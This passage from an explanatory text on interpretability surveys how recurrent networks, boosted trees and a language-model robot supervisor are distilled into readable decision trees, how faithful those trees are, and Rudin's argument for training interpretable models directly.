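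The AUC values for GRUs in the table measure the teachers, not the trees that imitate them, so they show how much AUC a GRU loses when it is trained to be easier to copy. Agreement between GRU and tree ranged from 81% for deaths in hospital to 93% for several other outcomes. A tree's accuracy can differ from its GRU's by no more than their rate of disagreement, so the difference is at most 7 to 19 percentage points, depending on the outcome. The researchers compared the GRUs, but not the distilled trees, with trees trained on labels, so these results don't show whether distillation produced better trees.

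### What the tree can use of the past

A GRU carries information forward in its hidden state, but the tree does not receive that state. The paper's description implies that the tree receives only the measurements for the current time step, such as heart rate and oxygen level. It can use the past only if one of those measurements summarizes it. For example, the tree that predicts whether HIV patients will keep taking their drugs tests the viral load at the start of treatment and the number of earlier treatments.

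In one artificial task, each step has 14 yes-or-no features, and the label is 1 if the first feature is on and a hidden process is in a particular state. A GRU can work out the state partly from earlier steps. The smallest distilled tree instead requires the fourth feature to be on and the fifth to be off. In the correct state, the fifth feature is always off, but the fourth is on only half the time, so the tree misses about half of the cases labelled 1.

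A tree with short paths can still be unfaithful to the model it was distilled from. Wu and colleagues showed the sepsis trees to a specialist, who found it sensible that the ventilation tree tested breathing rate and blood gases. The tree for deaths in hospital looked odd because it gave a high risk to some young patients with no organ failure and a low risk to others who had it. The specialist's questions led to ideas about missing variables in the data. However, this tree had only 81% fidelity, so the GRU may not follow the odd rule.

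Combining the GRU with a hidden Markov model can restore some memory. The Markov model moves among a fixed set of states with certain probabilities, much like a weighted automaton. It makes the basic prediction, the GRU corrects it, and the tree has to imitate only the correction. For ventilation, the combination reached an AUC of 0.88 with a path length of 28, while the GRU alone needed 60. However, a person would also have to read the Markov model's 50 states.

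### Separate trees for separate groups

One small tree may be unable to cover every kind of patient. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, divide the inputs into regions that an expert would recognize, such as surgical and non-surgical patients, and fit one tree to each. The penalty is the path length in the most complex region:

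$$\Omega(W) = \max_{r}\; \Omega_r(W)$$

Penalizing the sum of the regions' complexity works badly, because training can reduce the sum by giving everyone in an easy region the same answer and leaving the hard regions as complex as before. Penalizing the maximum prevents this, but it acts on only one region at a time, and training took about nine times as long. The final version spreads the penalty over the few most complex regions, which removes the slowdown.

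In a small artificial example with noisy training data, a network with a single-tree penalty was 84.5% accurate, with an average path of 6.3 tests. A network with the regional penalty was 93.1% accurate with 8.2 tests, and one with no penalty was 83.0% accurate with 17.9 tests. On six real datasets, including intensive care and HIV data, the trees agreed with their networks on 89% of cases on average. These networks used only a patient's current data, so the results don't measure dependencies over time.

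Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) do not want their network to agree perfectly with its tree. In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, they explain that such a network would have no advantage over the tree, and they hope theirs will depart from the tree on difficult cases. These departures help the network's accuracy, but they also mean that the tree's explanation tends to fail on the cases people would most like explained.

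### Students that pass hard cases to the teacher

If the student is reliable on easy cases, it can answer those and leave the others to the teacher. Let $c$ be the share of cases that the student answers, $a_S$ its accuracy on them, and $a_T$ the teacher's accuracy on the rest. The accuracy of the combination is

$$c\,a_S + (1-c)\,a_T$$

If a student answers 80% of texts with 97% accuracy, and the teacher answers the harder remainder with 80% accuracy, their combined accuracy is 93.6%. Most answers then come from a readable model, but the teacher has to stay available for the other 20% of texts, and its answers remain unexplained.

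Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson (2026), in *Teaching a Tree to Recover*, grew such a student from the answers of a large language model, GPT-6 Luna. The setting is a simulated warehouse robot that sometimes gets stuck. Every two seconds a supervisor reads a status report and decides whether to do nothing, plan a new route, wait, or call a human, among other options. The tree learns as follows:

1. A program reduces the report to 13 features with a few levels each, such as whether the robot has been still for at least four seconds and what is blocking its route.
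2. If a trusted rule in the tree matches these features, the tree answers. Otherwise the language model answers, and its answer becomes a rule. The tree trusts a rule once the model has confirmed it in two separate runs.
3. If the model later contradicts a rule, the tree splits it at the first feature on which the two situations differ.
4. After each run, the simulator replays it without each of the supervisor's actions. A rule goes back to the language model for a new answer if ten of its actions turn out to have been unnecessary or harmful and almost none were needed.

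Across the 200 training layouts, the average number of questions put to the language model fell from 1.8 to 0.1 per run, and the tree handled 98% of the checks. Most checks were probably easy, because each run has around 25 of them and the supervisor acted fewer than three times per run. Together, the tree and model reached the right outcome in 198 of the 200 layouts, averaged over three repetitions.

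The researchers then ran the finished trees without the language model. The trees had a rule for 99% of checks and did nothing on the rest. On average, they got 18.3 of 20 new layouts right, compared with 16.3 for the language model alone. They averaged 94.7 on a further 100. The trees probably did better than the model partly because they were faster. Their answers took effect one control cycle after the report, while the model's took about eight. Trees grown without the replays also got 18 of the 20 right. But rules the researchers wrote by hand did as well as the learned trees, getting 18 of the 20 and 95 of the 100 right.

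Some decisions weren't sensible even when the outcome was correct. According to the replays, only 41% of the actions during training were needed, compared with 67% for the hand-written rules. Many of the unneeded actions were waits for pedestrians who would have moved out of the way anyway. The language model had taught the robot to wait for every pedestrian, and the replays removed this rule in all three repetitions. Ceder and colleagues improved the tree here by departing from the language model, so the tree is better as a replacement for that model than as an explanation of it. The tree's inputs were also a table of meaningful features that people had designed, which makes the task much easier for a tree than ordinary text would.

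### Whether readable models have to be less accurate

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict, although much of this work assumes they must. When the data consist of meaningful features, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. People who can read a model can also find and fix errors in the data, which may improve accuracy more than a complex model would. In Rudin's example, a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but reading the results and reprocessing the data brought significant gains. The most accurate models were sparse.

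Rudin therefore recommends training a readable model directly for high-stakes decisions. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build one. A main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, but according to Rudin, a list of three rules based on age and past crimes predicts new arrests just as accurately.

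COMPAS also illustrates the objection to explaining a model with a student. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a student can use race to predict the scores even if COMPAS does not use it. A student that agrees with its teacher 90% of the time also gives a wrong explanation for the other 10%. This is less of a problem for a single prediction, because anyone who can run both models can check whether they agree on that input. But the check cannot detect a case like ProPublica's, in which the two models may reach the same answer in different ways.

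On tabular data, recent evidence mostly supports Rudin. In *A Rectification-Based Approach for Distilling Boosted Trees into Decision Trees*, Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues compared single trees with boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many trees and are among the most accurate models for tables. They kept only datasets on which the boosted trees won, so their results should overstate the usual gap. Even so, the single trees were 0.3 to 9 points less accurate, with a median gap of about 3. On data about repeat offenders, the gap was one point.

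Making the single trees agree with the boosted ones on every test case made them much larger. For each test case on which the two disagreed, the researchers derived a rule that the boosted trees always follow and edited the single tree to follow it. On a dataset about whether chemicals biodegrade, agreement on the test cases rose from 87% to 100%, but the tree grew from 30 nodes to 57,826. On the data about repeat offenders, the tree grew only from 63 nodes to 193.

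The clinical and speech data that Wu and colleagues used are a harder test because each time step is a row of meaningful measurements, but the order of the rows also matters. Trees trained on the labels reached AUCs of 0.851 for ventilation, 0.760 for deaths among HIV patients and 0.867 for speech, while the best GRUs without a penalty reached 0.893, 0.851 and 0.962. Someone following Rudin's advice would add features that describe the past, such as the change in blood oxygen over the last six hours, and this might close part of the gap. A GRU doesn't need anyone to guess which features to add, because it learns its own summary of the past.

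Rudin does not test her argument on language, where words are a poor substitute for meaningful features. Results from other studies are mixed. On the Stanford film-review sentences, the Naive Bayes model trained directly on the labels came within five points of Murdoch and Szlam's LSTM and beat their distilled phrase lists, as Rudin would expect. But at predicting the next word, Suresh and colleagues' directly trained n-gram model performed far worse than their LSTM.

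J-Miner's internal variables are closer to the meaningful features Rudin has in mind, but they can only come from a transformer. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers fit Rudin's advice more directly but require far more computation.
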